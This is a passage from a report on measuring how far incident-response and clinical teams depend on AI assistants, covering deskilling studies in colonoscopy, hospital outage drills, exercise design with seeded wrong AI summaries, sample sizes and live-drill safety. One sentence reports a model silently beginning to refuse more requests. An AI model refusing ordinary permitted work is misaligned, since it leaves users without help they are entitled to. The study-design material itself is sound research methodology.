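Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had warned of this risk in 2019. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' unaided skill.

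The last row of the table casts some doubt on this explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite another trial in which the same AI device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with the AI on should have been about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). If the patients had changed, so that a fully skilled doctor would find adenomas in only 22.4% of them, it should have been about 27% (22.4 × 1.2). The actual figure was 25.3%, which is closer to the second estimate. This rough comparison suggests a cause that affected every examination in the second period. The doctors could still be that cause if they had become less careful both with and without the AI.

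The patients and the workload changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The clinics used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the clinics recorded no reason for more than a third of the examinations. They also did not record how long the doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether busier doctors hurried. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

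A Norwegian follow-up came closer to a true withdrawal of AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

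| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the study excludes a very large loss but not a moderate one. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they did their last-phase examinations an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

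The two studies may not contradict each other. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect might fade once the AI has gone. If so, people would do worst just after losing the AI, which is when an incident responder would have to act. Another difference is that the AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may have paid little attention to it.

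Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons. It is therefore uncertain whether AI reduces skill in colonoscopy at all, and an organisation should test its own staff instead of assuming a six-point loss or no loss.

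### Rehearsing the loss of hospital records

Hospitals have practised working without computers since before they had much AI. These drills are the most developed model for taking digital tools away from a whole organisation.

Much of the value of these exercises comes from preparing for them. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes an exercise at a German university hospital. The organisers spent eight months asking every department which of its processes depended on computers and which failures would be critical, then worked out paper substitutes with the departments affected. Radiology, for instance, would take requests on printed forms and read images on the scanner itself. The hospital advised departments to keep the forms in print, since a plan stored on the network would be lost too. A security team could make a similar list for its AI by asking which decisions start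 from an AI summary and where else it could find the facts in that summary.

*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at a South Korean hospital in July 2024. Sixty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff sat at computers in one room and took seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment. Electronic records and ordering were down, but the network still worked, so staff used an emergency prescription program built on the hospital's internal messaging. All seven patients completed their visits in 25 to 47 minutes each. The drill exposed gaps in user permissions and in how the emergency program classified prescriptions, which the hospital could fix before a real outage.

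The drill was a weak test of dependence. Bae and colleagues compared it with the previous year's training but not with the same seven visits under normal conditions, so the times do not show how much the outage slowed anyone down. Because everyone was in one room, the drill also left out the difficulty of finding out what other departments are doing, which staff spread over a real hospital would face.

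Real outages have revealed problems that an overly simple exercise scenario can miss. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care*, describe eight hours without the clinical information system in a London intensive care unit. Staff could open an offline chart on any networked computer if the server failed, or use printouts from designated machines if the network failed. The plan allowed care to continue on paper, but the network failed only in places, and staff took longer than they should have to work out which kind of failure they had. Responders who lose an AI assistant could also have trouble telling whether it has crashed, has lost its connection to one set of logs, or has nothing new to report.

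Planned maintenance offers a cheaper opportunity for such exercises. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how staff at one hospital practised prescribing and dispensing with the emergency program before a scheduled shutdown of the information system. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* used a planned update to study workload and crowding in three Swedish emergency departments. Any organisation that has to take its AI offline for an upgrade could measure its responders' work in the same way.

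Records drills differ from AI withdrawal because staff cannot work out a patient's allergies or last drug dose if the record is missing. An AI summary is usually built from evidence that is still available, so staff who lose it mainly need more time and judgement. A hospital that loses its records will often also lose the AI that reads them, so a poor result in a records drill could come from either loss.

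### Whether a worse result without AI shows over-reliance

An unaided scenario can show that a team depends on its AI, if the team's result falls below an acceptable standard. Doing much worse without the AI does not show that the team relies on it too much, because over-reliance is a way of responding to AI advice, and the team receives none in this scenario.

Over-reliance can even fall as skills fade. Suppose an analyst could once have spotted an intrusion that the AI wrongly dismisses, but no longer can. By the strict definition, following the AI used to be over-reliance but no longer is, because the analyst would do no better alone. A team whose skills are fading could therefore show less and less over-reliance when organisers compare its performance with its own current unaided results. Organisers would need an older or outside standard to detect the decline.

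A drop in performance can also have several causes other than lost skill. Suppose a company buys an AI assistant, then cuts its security team from eight analysts to five and cancels a good log-search tool. If it then tests the team on incidents as difficult as those it used before the purchase, the team could do worse because it has fewer analysts and no search tool.

| Conditions | Incidents handled correctly |
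|---|---|
| Before the AI: eight analysts with the search tool | 80% |
| With the AI: five analysts | 90% |
| AI removed: five analysts, no search tool | 55% |
| AI removed, search tool restored | 65% |
| AI removed, search tool and three analysts restored | 75% |

Removing the AI lowers performance from 90% to 55%, a fall of 35 points. Ten of these points are the AI's improvement over the old arrangement. Restoring the search tool recovers another ten, so they reflect lost information, and restoring the extra analysts recovers ten more, which reflect staffing. The remaining five could reflect lost skill. The split between tool and staff might differ if the company restored the analysts first, because extra people are more useful when they have a search tool. A manager who saw only the overall fall might send everyone on a training course, although renewing the software licence would achieve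 more.

Three comparisons help to separate these causes, and each has a weakness.

| Comparison | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the team back its pre-AI tools | How much of the drop comes from missing information | People may have forgotten how to use the tools |
| Use the team's own pre-AI record | Whether the team now does worse than it once did | Incidents, staff and workload may have changed |
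| Test similar people who never had the AI | Whether AI users do worse than they would have without it | The groups may differ in other ways |

Restoring old tools works best after a short refresher. If an hour's practice brings the team back to its former level, the team was only out of practice, which is much easier to fix than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues used the pre-AI record as their comparison, and the suspended screening programme shows how easily outside events can distort such a comparison. An organisation that has not yet bought its AI can avoid much of this problem by recording unaided exercises now and repeating equivalent ones later.

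People who never had the AI are becoming harder to find, but new staff or staff at a sister organisation may serve as a comparison group. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily have affected the result. Such a comparison also cannot distinguish a skill that people have lost from one that they never learned.

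Even proven dependence may be reasonable. The imaginary security team's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than before the AI when the AI works, and 25 points lower when it doesn't. If the AI is unavailable for 10 incidents in 10,000, the team handles about 999 more incidents correctly when it has the AI and 2 or 3 fewer when it doesn't. The old arrangement would be better on average only if the AI were unavailable in more than about 29% of incidents (10/35). Few organisations would keep three extra analysts to guard against such a small, rare loss.

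The calculation changes if the AI tends to fail during the worst incidents. An intruder may disable it, or a flood may cut the connection to the company that hosts it. If a failure during such an incident does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls from 29% to about 4%. Average availability is then a poor guide, and the organisation needs to know which emergencies would also make the AI unavailable.

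Responders who lose the AI don't have to do everything they could do with it. At the water company, an operator who can no longer tell a faulty sensor from an attack can still stop the dosing pump, hold the water back and test a sample by hand. If the team reliably does this before 03:40, its dependence on the AI for a full diagnosis may be acceptable.

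## How to design a fair comparison

Many of the results so far have more than one possible explanation. For example, the TalTech analysts handled similar incidents twice, so practice may explain some of the time they saved. An organisation planning its own exercise can rule out many such explanations beforehand, as the water company's incident shows.

### Start from a decision

The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. If the water company has to decide whether its night teams may act on an AI summary alone or must check another source first, it needs to compare teams that receive a wrong summary with teams that receive none.

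| Decision | Comparison that informs it |
|---|---|
| Should teams check another source before acting? | Seeded error against unaided |
| Is the AI worth its price? | Sound data against unaided, and seeded error against unaided |
| Does the company need extra staff on call in case the AI fails? | Withdrawal against unaided, and against the 03:40 deadline |

The company also has to define "unaided". For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials that compare people with and without AI. One pointed out that a control group always has some technology, so the measured effect is relative to that technology. Programmers who work without an AI assistant, for example, may still have autocomplete. If the water company would buy a log-search tool after cancelling the AI, its unaided teams should have that tool.

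The organiser should choose the main measure before the exercise, such as whether the team stops the dosing pump and holds the water back by 03:40. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends both this and stating in advance how large a difference would matter. An organiser who instead looks through 15 unrelated results afterwards has a 54% chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" difference even if the AI has no effect (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

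### Four incidents of equal difficulty

A team that has solved an incident once cannot face it afresh, so the company needs four incidents that are different but equally hard.

| Incident | What is happening | Plausible wrong explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An intruder raises the sodium hydroxide dose | Faulty pH sensor | Second sensor, settings log, remote-access log |
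| B | A technician's typing error cuts the chlorine dose | Dirty chlorine analyser | Second analyser, settings log, technician's work record |
| C | A valve sticks open and drains a storage tank | Firefighters drawing water | Fire service log, valve position, flow meters in the town |
| D | A damaged filter lets cloudy water through | Routine filter cleaning | Cleaning schedule, second cloudiness reading, filter pressure |

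In each incident, the team has 75 minutes between the alarm and the first harm. Three records contradict the wrong explanation, and two people have to combine what they know to see the contradiction. The writers prepare a sound summary and a wrong one for each of the four incidents, so that any incident can appear in any of the four scenarios.

Writing these summaries in advance is safer than letting the AI produce them live. A provider can change a model without telling its users, so a team that takes part in March might work with a different system from one that takes part in May. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests. If responders normally ask the AI follow-up questions, the organisers need a fixed version of the model and a record of every answer.

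If the company matches the incidents so closely that every alarm is real and every reassuring explanation is wrong, teams will soon learn to ignore reassurance. The company can prevent this by adding a few short, unscored incidents in which the alarm is false and the AI correctly says so.

Writers can easily misjudge how hard an incident is, so a few teams that will not take part in the main exercise should first try all four incidents unaided. An incident cannot show a benefit from sound data if every unaided team handles it, or harm from a wrong summary if every unaided team fails it.

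### Rotating the teams

Each team then works through all four incidents, with a different kind of AI data each time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Unaided, A | Sound, C | Seeded error, D | Withdrawal, B |
| Team 2 | Sound, B | Unaided, D | Withdrawal, C | Seeded error, A |
| Team 3 | Seeded error, C | Withdrawal, A | Unaided, B | Sound, D |
| Team 4 | Withdrawal, D | Seeded error, B | Sound, A | Unaided, C |

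Every kind of AI data appears once in each round, once with each incident and once with each team. If incident C is harder than the others, or if teams improve with practice, this affects all four kinds about equally. A company with eight or twelve teams can repeat the pattern.

Nuclear engineers have long used a similar method to test control rooms. *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 guide for the US nuclear regulator by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, gives an example of what can go wrong without it. A weak crew gets the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets the difficult ones. Both succeed, so the engineers approve the control room, although the weak crew would have failed the difficult scenarios. The guide advises against assigning scenarios at random when there are only a few crews, because random assignment reliably balances the groups only when there are many.

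Even with rotation, a team can carry a lesson from one round to the next. O'Hara and colleagues describe an operator who overlooks a reading in one scenario and therefore makes sure to check it in the next. Similarly, Team 3 may catch the seeded error in round 1 and then distrust the sound summary in round 4, which would make sound data look less useful than they are.

To reduce this effect, teams can practise on other incidents until they stop improving, and organisers can hold back all feedback until everyone has finished. Longer gaps between rounds help people forget, but they also give teams more time to talk to each other. If there are enough teams, organisers can also analyse round 1 separately, since no earlier round could have influenced it.

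### What "without AI" takes away

Taking away an AI assistant can remove facts, the way it presents them, or just the label "AI". A fair comparison gives both groups the same facts, which researchers call information parity, unless the organisers also want to study the loss of facts.

Suppose the water company's assistant can read the contractors' work schedule, but the night team cannot. An unaided team then cannot discover that nobody had booked the contractor who logged in at 02:10. If it does worse than an aided team, the reason may be this missing fact rather than a lack of help with reasoning. The company could separate the possible causes by testing five versions of the incident with sound data. The success rates are invented.

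| Version | What the team has | Teams that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The records it can normally open | 50% |
| 2 | The same, plus the contractors' schedule | 68% |
| 3 | The relevant records from version 2, gathered on one screen | 76% |
| 4 | The same screen, plus an unsigned summary with a diagnosis and advice | 84% |
| 5 | The same screen and summary, labelled "AI" | 82% |

Comparing each version with the one before shows what each addition contributes. Access to the schedule adds 18 points. Presentation adds 16, of which 8 come from gathering the records and 8 from the written diagnosis and advice. The label takes away 2, perhaps because some people distrust an AI. Someone who compared only versions 1 and 5 would attribute all 32 points to the AI, although the company could gain more than half of them by giving its night teams access to the schedule.

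The summary in version 4 is unsigned because any other name would have its own effect. If the company attributed the text to a senior engineer, for instance, it would be comparing trust in an AI with trust in a senior colleague.

Morey and colleagues gave nursing students a prediction, annotations, both or neither, which let them separate the effects of the two. Comparing only two conditions, the full display and no AI, would not have shown that the prediction had the stronger effect.

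The screen itself can also distort the result, since an aided team might do better simply because its screen is easier to read. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder with the same layout and the AI features disabled. At the water company, the control team could keep the AI's panel, which would list the latest log entries in chronological order instead.

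Parity needs extra care when the summary is wrong. The false summary of incident A leaves out the contractor's login. If the gathered records in version 3 leave it out too, the team sees no AI text but still works from the AI's misleading selection of records. That setup can test whether the selection alone misleads people, but the unaided teams in the main comparison need the full records.

Few organisations can test all five versions, so most will have to choose the control that fits their decision. Version 3 is the right control for a company that might buy a better log screen instead of an AI. A company preparing for an outage should remove everything the outage would make unavailable, including the schedule if only the AI can open it. Information parity would make that exercise easier than a real outage.

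### Teams that expect a trick and scorers who know too much

People who know they are in an exercise about AI may check the summary far more carefully than they normally would. Organisers can reduce this by giving every team the same neutral instruction, for example that the AI is the one they normally use and can make mistakes, and by making sure that most of the AI data in a session are sound. Afterwards, they should ask each team what it thought the exercise was testing and check whether the teams that guessed correctly behaved differently.

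Staff who run the exercise can give the answer away without meaning to. A controller who knows that the summary is wrong may hesitate when a team says it will recalibrate the sensor. O'Hara and colleagues recommend scripting answers to likely questions and, where possible, keeping the details of the scenario from both the participants and the staff who deal with them. A controller playing the technician could then tell the team when the technician replaced the sensor, but nothing more. Someone in another room who knows the whole scenario could watch for danger.

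Responders can usually see whether they have the AI, so, as Paskov and colleagues note, measured effects include people's expectations of AI as well as what the AI contributes. This is often acceptable for an organisation, since its staff will have the same expectations in a real incident. It matters more when someone uses the result to rank AI products.

It is easier to keep scorers from knowing which teams had AI-provided data. Someone who expects the AI to help may judge an aided team's vague diagnosis more kindly. The company can remove references to the AI from transcripts, shuffle them and give them to two people who had no other role in the exercise. If the two often disagree, the scoring rules need more work. Where possible, measures such as the time the pump stopped should come from equipment logs, so that they don't depend on a scorer's judgment.

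### People who will not work without AI

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how hard it has become to find people willing to work without AI. In August 2025 it began an experiment with experienced open-source programmers, paying them $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

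More programmers declined to take part than in METR's earlier study because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks suggested that AI reduced working time by 18% among those who had also been in the earlier study and by 4% among new recruits. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may have put some people off.

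Incident exercises avoid part of this problem because the organisers choose the incidents. But responders can still swap shifts to avoid an unaided round, or make little effort in it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. A two-hour exercise in paid time already has most of these features. Rotation also helps because nobody has to work without the AI in every round. Organisers should still record who drops out and from which scenario.

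Some people agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger risk in these studies than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot obtain the drug. Participants may not think of using AI as cheating, since search engines now answer questions with AI-written text. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, evaluators usually cannot prevent every breach of the rules, so they should report what they did to limit breaches.

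The researchers in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested several remedies. Organisers can supply computers that block AI services, run aided and unaided sessions at different times, and reward people for following the rules. After the exercise, they can also offer an amnesty to participants who admit to using AI. Hunter and colleagues warn of a similar risk in reliance drills, where staff may turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the planted mistakes.

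Simply excluding the teams that cheated can bias the result, because they may be the ones that most needed help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep every team in the group to which the organisers assigned it, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. The cost is that cheating makes the AI's effect look smaller. Suppose 80% of teams succeed with sound AI data and 50% without AI, but a fifth of the unaided teams secretly use an equally good AI. The unaided group's success rate is then:

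0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

The measured difference is 24 points instead of 30. If the organisers know only 80% of the group followed the rules, they can estimate the full effect as 24/0.8 = 30 points. This correction assumes the cheating teams would otherwise have gained as much from the AI as the rest.

Sometimes a team in the aided scenario never opens the AI summary. It should stay in the aided group, but the organisers should record this, because a team that never read a wrong summary has not shown that it can spot the error.

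### What to measure

The main measure decides whether the incident ended well. Further measures help to explain why.

| Measure | How to record it at the water company |
|---|---|
| Time to correct diagnosis | Minutes from the alarm until the team names the true cause and keeps to it |
| Harmful actions | Steps on a list written beforehand, such as recalibrating a working sensor, letting affected water leave or closing the works without need |
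| Independent checks | Sources other than the AI that the team consults before its first major action |
| Errors reported | False statements in the summary that the team reports, and true statements that it wrongly reports as false |
| Confidence | Each person's estimate, from 0% to 100%, that the diagnosis is right |

Average diagnosis times are misleading when some teams never find the cause. Suppose 5 of 10 unaided teams find it, in an average of 20 minutes, and 9 of 10 aided teams find it, in an average of 25. The aided average could be higher even if the AI slowed no one down, because it may have helped four weaker teams reach a late answer instead of none. A better measure is the share of teams that have the right diagnosis after, say, 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

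A check counts as independent only if it could have revealed the error. Asking the AI whether it is sure does not count, and neither does reading a second AI report based on the same faulty sensor. The organisers should also record what the team concluded from each check, because an analyst can open the remote-access log and overlook the contractor's login.

The score should also count true statements wrongly reported as errors, since a team that reports only the three false statements has done much better than one that also reports the nine true ones.

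Confidence is useful only when compared with accuracy, which is simple if teams give their confidence as a percentage. If ten teams are each 90% sure and six are right, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Yusifbayli instead asked the TalTech analysts to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and it rose on 12 incidents when they had Copilot. A 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so nobody can tell whether the increase was justified.

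The Brier score measures this for each answer. It is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- 90% sure and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 60% sure and wrong: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- 90% sure and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A lower score is better, and confident mistakes raise it most. If teams are as confident in the wrong summary as in the sound one, they probably cannot tell the two apart. The organisers should ask teams how confident they are at the same point in every scenario, preferably at the end, because the question may prompt people to check.

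Judging a result on any of these measures requires a standard. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish between two kinds, a fixed requirement and the performance of an accepted system. The 03:40 deadline is the first kind and the unaided teams' results serve as the second, so a team could meet one and miss the other.

### How many teams

Suppose the company believes that 80% of unaided teams handle the incident correctly and fears that only 50% do so after a wrong summary. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall this large, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If each team takes part in only one scenario, the usual formula for the number of teams in each group is:

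n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 39. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more teams.

| Success rates to compare | Teams in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 to 23 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 to 39 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 to 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 to 294 |

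Each result has to come from an independent team. Thirteen teams of three have 39 members, but the members of a team hear the same discussion and reach one decision, so they provide 13 results. If cheating shrinks the difference from 30 points to 24, as in the earlier example, the number of teams needed in each group rises to between 56 and 59.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much lower false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. That would raise the requirement from 36–39 teams per group to 61–66. This makes sense for research that others will build on. A water company deciding whether to require a two-minute check can accept a higher risk of a false alarm, because an unnecessary check would take only two minutes.

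Rotation reduces the number of teams needed because each team takes part in both scenarios. To detect the same fall from 80% to 50%, the company would need about 42 teams in all instead of 72 to 78, if a team's result in one scenario is unrelated to its result in the other. Few organisations have 42 teams, though the company would need fewer if the same teams tend to do well in both scenarios.

### How many seeded errors

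Suppose a team reviews a long queue of alerts that contains ten seeded errors and catches all ten. Its true miss rate may still be quite high. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which a team would catch ten in a row only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A team that catches all ten errors in an exercise could still miss one in four in the long run. It would have to catch 59 in a row to bring this upper limit on its miss rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that catching one does not make the next easier to catch.

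Spreading the seeded errors over ordinary work takes a long time. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one error per thousand items, an analyst who handles 50 alerts a day, 240 days a year, would see only 12 errors a year. Even if the analyst catches all 12, their true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

At one per hundred, the analyst would meet 120 seeded errors a year, or one every two days, and catching them all would lower the limit to about 2.5%. But someone who finds a planted mistake every other day will probably check more carefully than someone whose AI is almost always right, so the drill would measure an analyst who is more alert than usual. If the AI already makes mistakes about that often, the higher rate would distort the result less, though the company might learn as much by auditing how analysts handled the real mistakes.

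The organisation can keep the low rate of seeded errors by pooling results from many people, as with the doctors' emails. Together, twenty analysts would encounter 240 seeded errors a year.

### What six teams can show

Many organisations will have about six teams. They can use three scenarios, since six teams do not fit the four-team rotation: unaided, sound data and seeded error. Three scenarios have six possible orders, so each team can follow a different one. The organisation can then test withdrawal in a separate session.

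Six teams can provide statistical evidence only if the result is extreme, such as all six handling the incident correctly unaided and failing with the wrong summary. If the summary had no effect, all six teams would differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), but a split of five to one or more would occur about 22% of the time. Even if all six teams caught the error, as many as 39% of teams in general could still miss it.

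They are much better at revealing that a problem exists. If half of all similar teams would make a mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among six teams is 98%. The chance is 88% for a mistake that 30% of teams would make, and 47% for one that 10% would make. The company can therefore expect to find its common problems but miss many rare ones.

Suppose four of the six teams accept the wrong summary of incident A without anyone opening the remote-access log. The true share could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, so the company should not announce that two-thirds of its teams over-rely on AI. But the company may learn that the operators thought the analysts had checked the log, while the analysts thought the summary covered it. That is enough reason to name one person who must open the log, whatever the exact percentage.

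*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) supports this use of small studies, though it warns that a larger study is more likely to capture the important interactions. It argues that researchers should try to understand how AI help works and how different people use it, and that observers need to watch participants directly. A study with six teams would therefore probably gain more from an observer in each session and a short interview afterwards than from another questionnaire.

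Several organisations can also combine their results. Seven water companies with six teams each would have the 42 teams needed to detect a fall from 80% to 50%, if they used the same incidents, AI texts and scoring rules. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of tasks so that no organisation would have to pay for all the scenarios itself. The companies would have to run their exercises at about the same time, before word of the wrong summaries spread between them.

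## How to run these exercises without causing harm

A false AI summary does little damage in a simulator, but in a working control room it could lead someone to leave a dangerous pump running. Hunter and colleagues therefore want organisers to assess the risks before a reliance drill and check for harm afterwards.

### Realism and risk

An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives the most realistic results, but it can hurt someone because the false data reach people making real decisions. A simulator avoids this danger but may make people more wary than usual.

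Hunter and colleagues think the right balance depends on how confident organisers are that they can stop a drill before it causes serious harm. Organisers should be less confident where people work under time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where there are few fail-safes. The water company's incident meets most of these conditions. The team has 75 minutes, nobody can recall water that has left the site, and few other people are awake to notice a mistake. The company should therefore rehearse it in a simulator. A live test would be safer for checking whether a manager questions a wrong AI forecast of next month's chemical orders, because a colleague can correct the order the next day.

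Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, because misleading the user of an AI system there even once would be extremely dangerous. For military operators in general, they recommend long sessions in a training environment, which recreate some of the strain of staying alert for hours.

Running a test on a separate system still requires care, because simulated data can reach the live one. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes before satellite data failed to confirm the attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, blames attack-simulation software that was then under test, and calls the usual story that someone loaded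 a training tape by mistake a distortion. The U.S. Space Force notes that the test was planned for an off-line backup system. NORAD later built an offsite facility for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the US government auditors at GAO.

There is still a good case for unannounced tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs exercises in which testers attack the live systems of banks and other financial firms without telling the security staff. These tests are secret because staff who knew about them would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. A misleadingly good result can cause harm if an organisation then drops a safeguard it needs.

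Simulators are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. In the engine fire experiment described earlier, nearly all the pilots followed a false warning even though they were in a simulator. Responders who make such a mistake in a simulator, where they are on guard, will probably make it in ordinary work too, unless they were careless because nothing was at stake. But even if they catch the error there, they might miss it on an ordinary shift. So it makes sense to start in a simulator and consider live drills only if responders do well there.

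### Inventing the incident as well as the error

Airports already insert false data into live work. Their X-ray machines sometimes project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag to test whether the security officer notices. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

An officer who misses the projected gun lets through a bag that does not contain it. Telling the officer that a bag with a real gun was safe would be far more dangerous. Organisers of live AI drills can also use an invented incident, rather than giving false AI output about a real one. For a security team, they could add a fictional alert to the queue and attach a false AI verdict only to that alert, so that an analyst who wrongly closes it does not ignore a real attack.

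| Where the false data appear | Realism | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Lower, because people know it is an exercise | False data leak into the live system |
| Invented incident within live work | High if the invention is convincing | The drill distracts people from real incidents |
| Real incident | Highest | Someone acts on the false data or fails to act |

Invented data has to be convincing. In the 2022 study, 51 airport officers rated 600 test images, and their ratings suggest that about 34% of such images contained a visual flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto a bag. If flaws are common, officers may learn to look for fakes instead of weapons. A fictional alert also needs matching entries in every log that an analyst might open.

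### Safeguards during a live drill

One safeguard is to block a participant's decision before it takes effect. In Hunter and colleagues' email example, the system can prevent doctors from sending anything during the drill, and the delay matters little because most of these emails are not urgent. A block cannot help when the harm comes from doing nothing. If a false summary persuades an operator to ignore an alarm, there is no command to intercept, so a controller needs a fixed time at which to step in. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes airport equipment that solved this problem by stopping the conveyor belt whenever an officer missed a projected image of a weapon.

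Hospitals that rehearse emergencies on working wards often agree in advance on reasons to cancel. *Enhancing Safety of a System-Wide In Situ Simulation Program Using No-Go Considerations* (Minors, Yusaf and colleagues, 2023) reports on 11 New York hospitals that checked for 13 such reasons before each exercise. They completed 223 of the 274 exercises they scheduled and cancelled or postponed the rest. LITFL's *In Situ Simulation*, a guide for clinicians, suggests using the number of patients on the unit and the staffing ratio as criteria. Fixed criteria help because organisers who have spent weeks preparing a drill may be reluctant to cancel it.

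Someone also needs the power to stop a drill that has begun. In the bank tests, the European Commission gives this power to the head of the small team that manages the test. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend all drills when the risk seems too high. A doctor could do this in an emergency without knowing whether a drill was under way.

In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. McGinnis, of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the US Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that the recording that started the drill contained the word "exercise" three times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The FCC later advised agencies to drop that sentence from exercises, according to KPBS's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

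The opposite mistake, taking a real alarm for part of the exercise, is just as dangerous. The water company could keep a second team on duty with accurate data and reserve one phrase for real events. When anyone uses that phrase, the controllers switch off all the false data and tell the team in the exercise which statements were false. If in doubt, everyone should treat the alarm as real.

Outside a simulator, false information has to be corrected immediately, so the earlier advice to hold back feedback until every team has finished does not apply. The Hawaiian agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and the correction took 38 minutes. McGinnis recommends sending corrections through the same systems as the original message. If the water company's false summary appeared on the AI panel and the shift manager's phone, the correction has to reach both.

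Organisers should remove false data from records after an exercise. Responders may copy a false summary into an incident ticket, a shift log or a patient's notes, and an AI assistant that searches old tickets could present it as evidence months later. BCSN's *Pre and Post In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2019) deals with a similar problem on hospital wards, where staff label mock drugs and equipment and count them before and after the exercise. Organisers of AI drills can give each false statement a hidden identifier, keep a separate list of what they planted, and search every record for the identifiers afterwards. They should also search for the wording itself, because people may retype a statement without its identifier.

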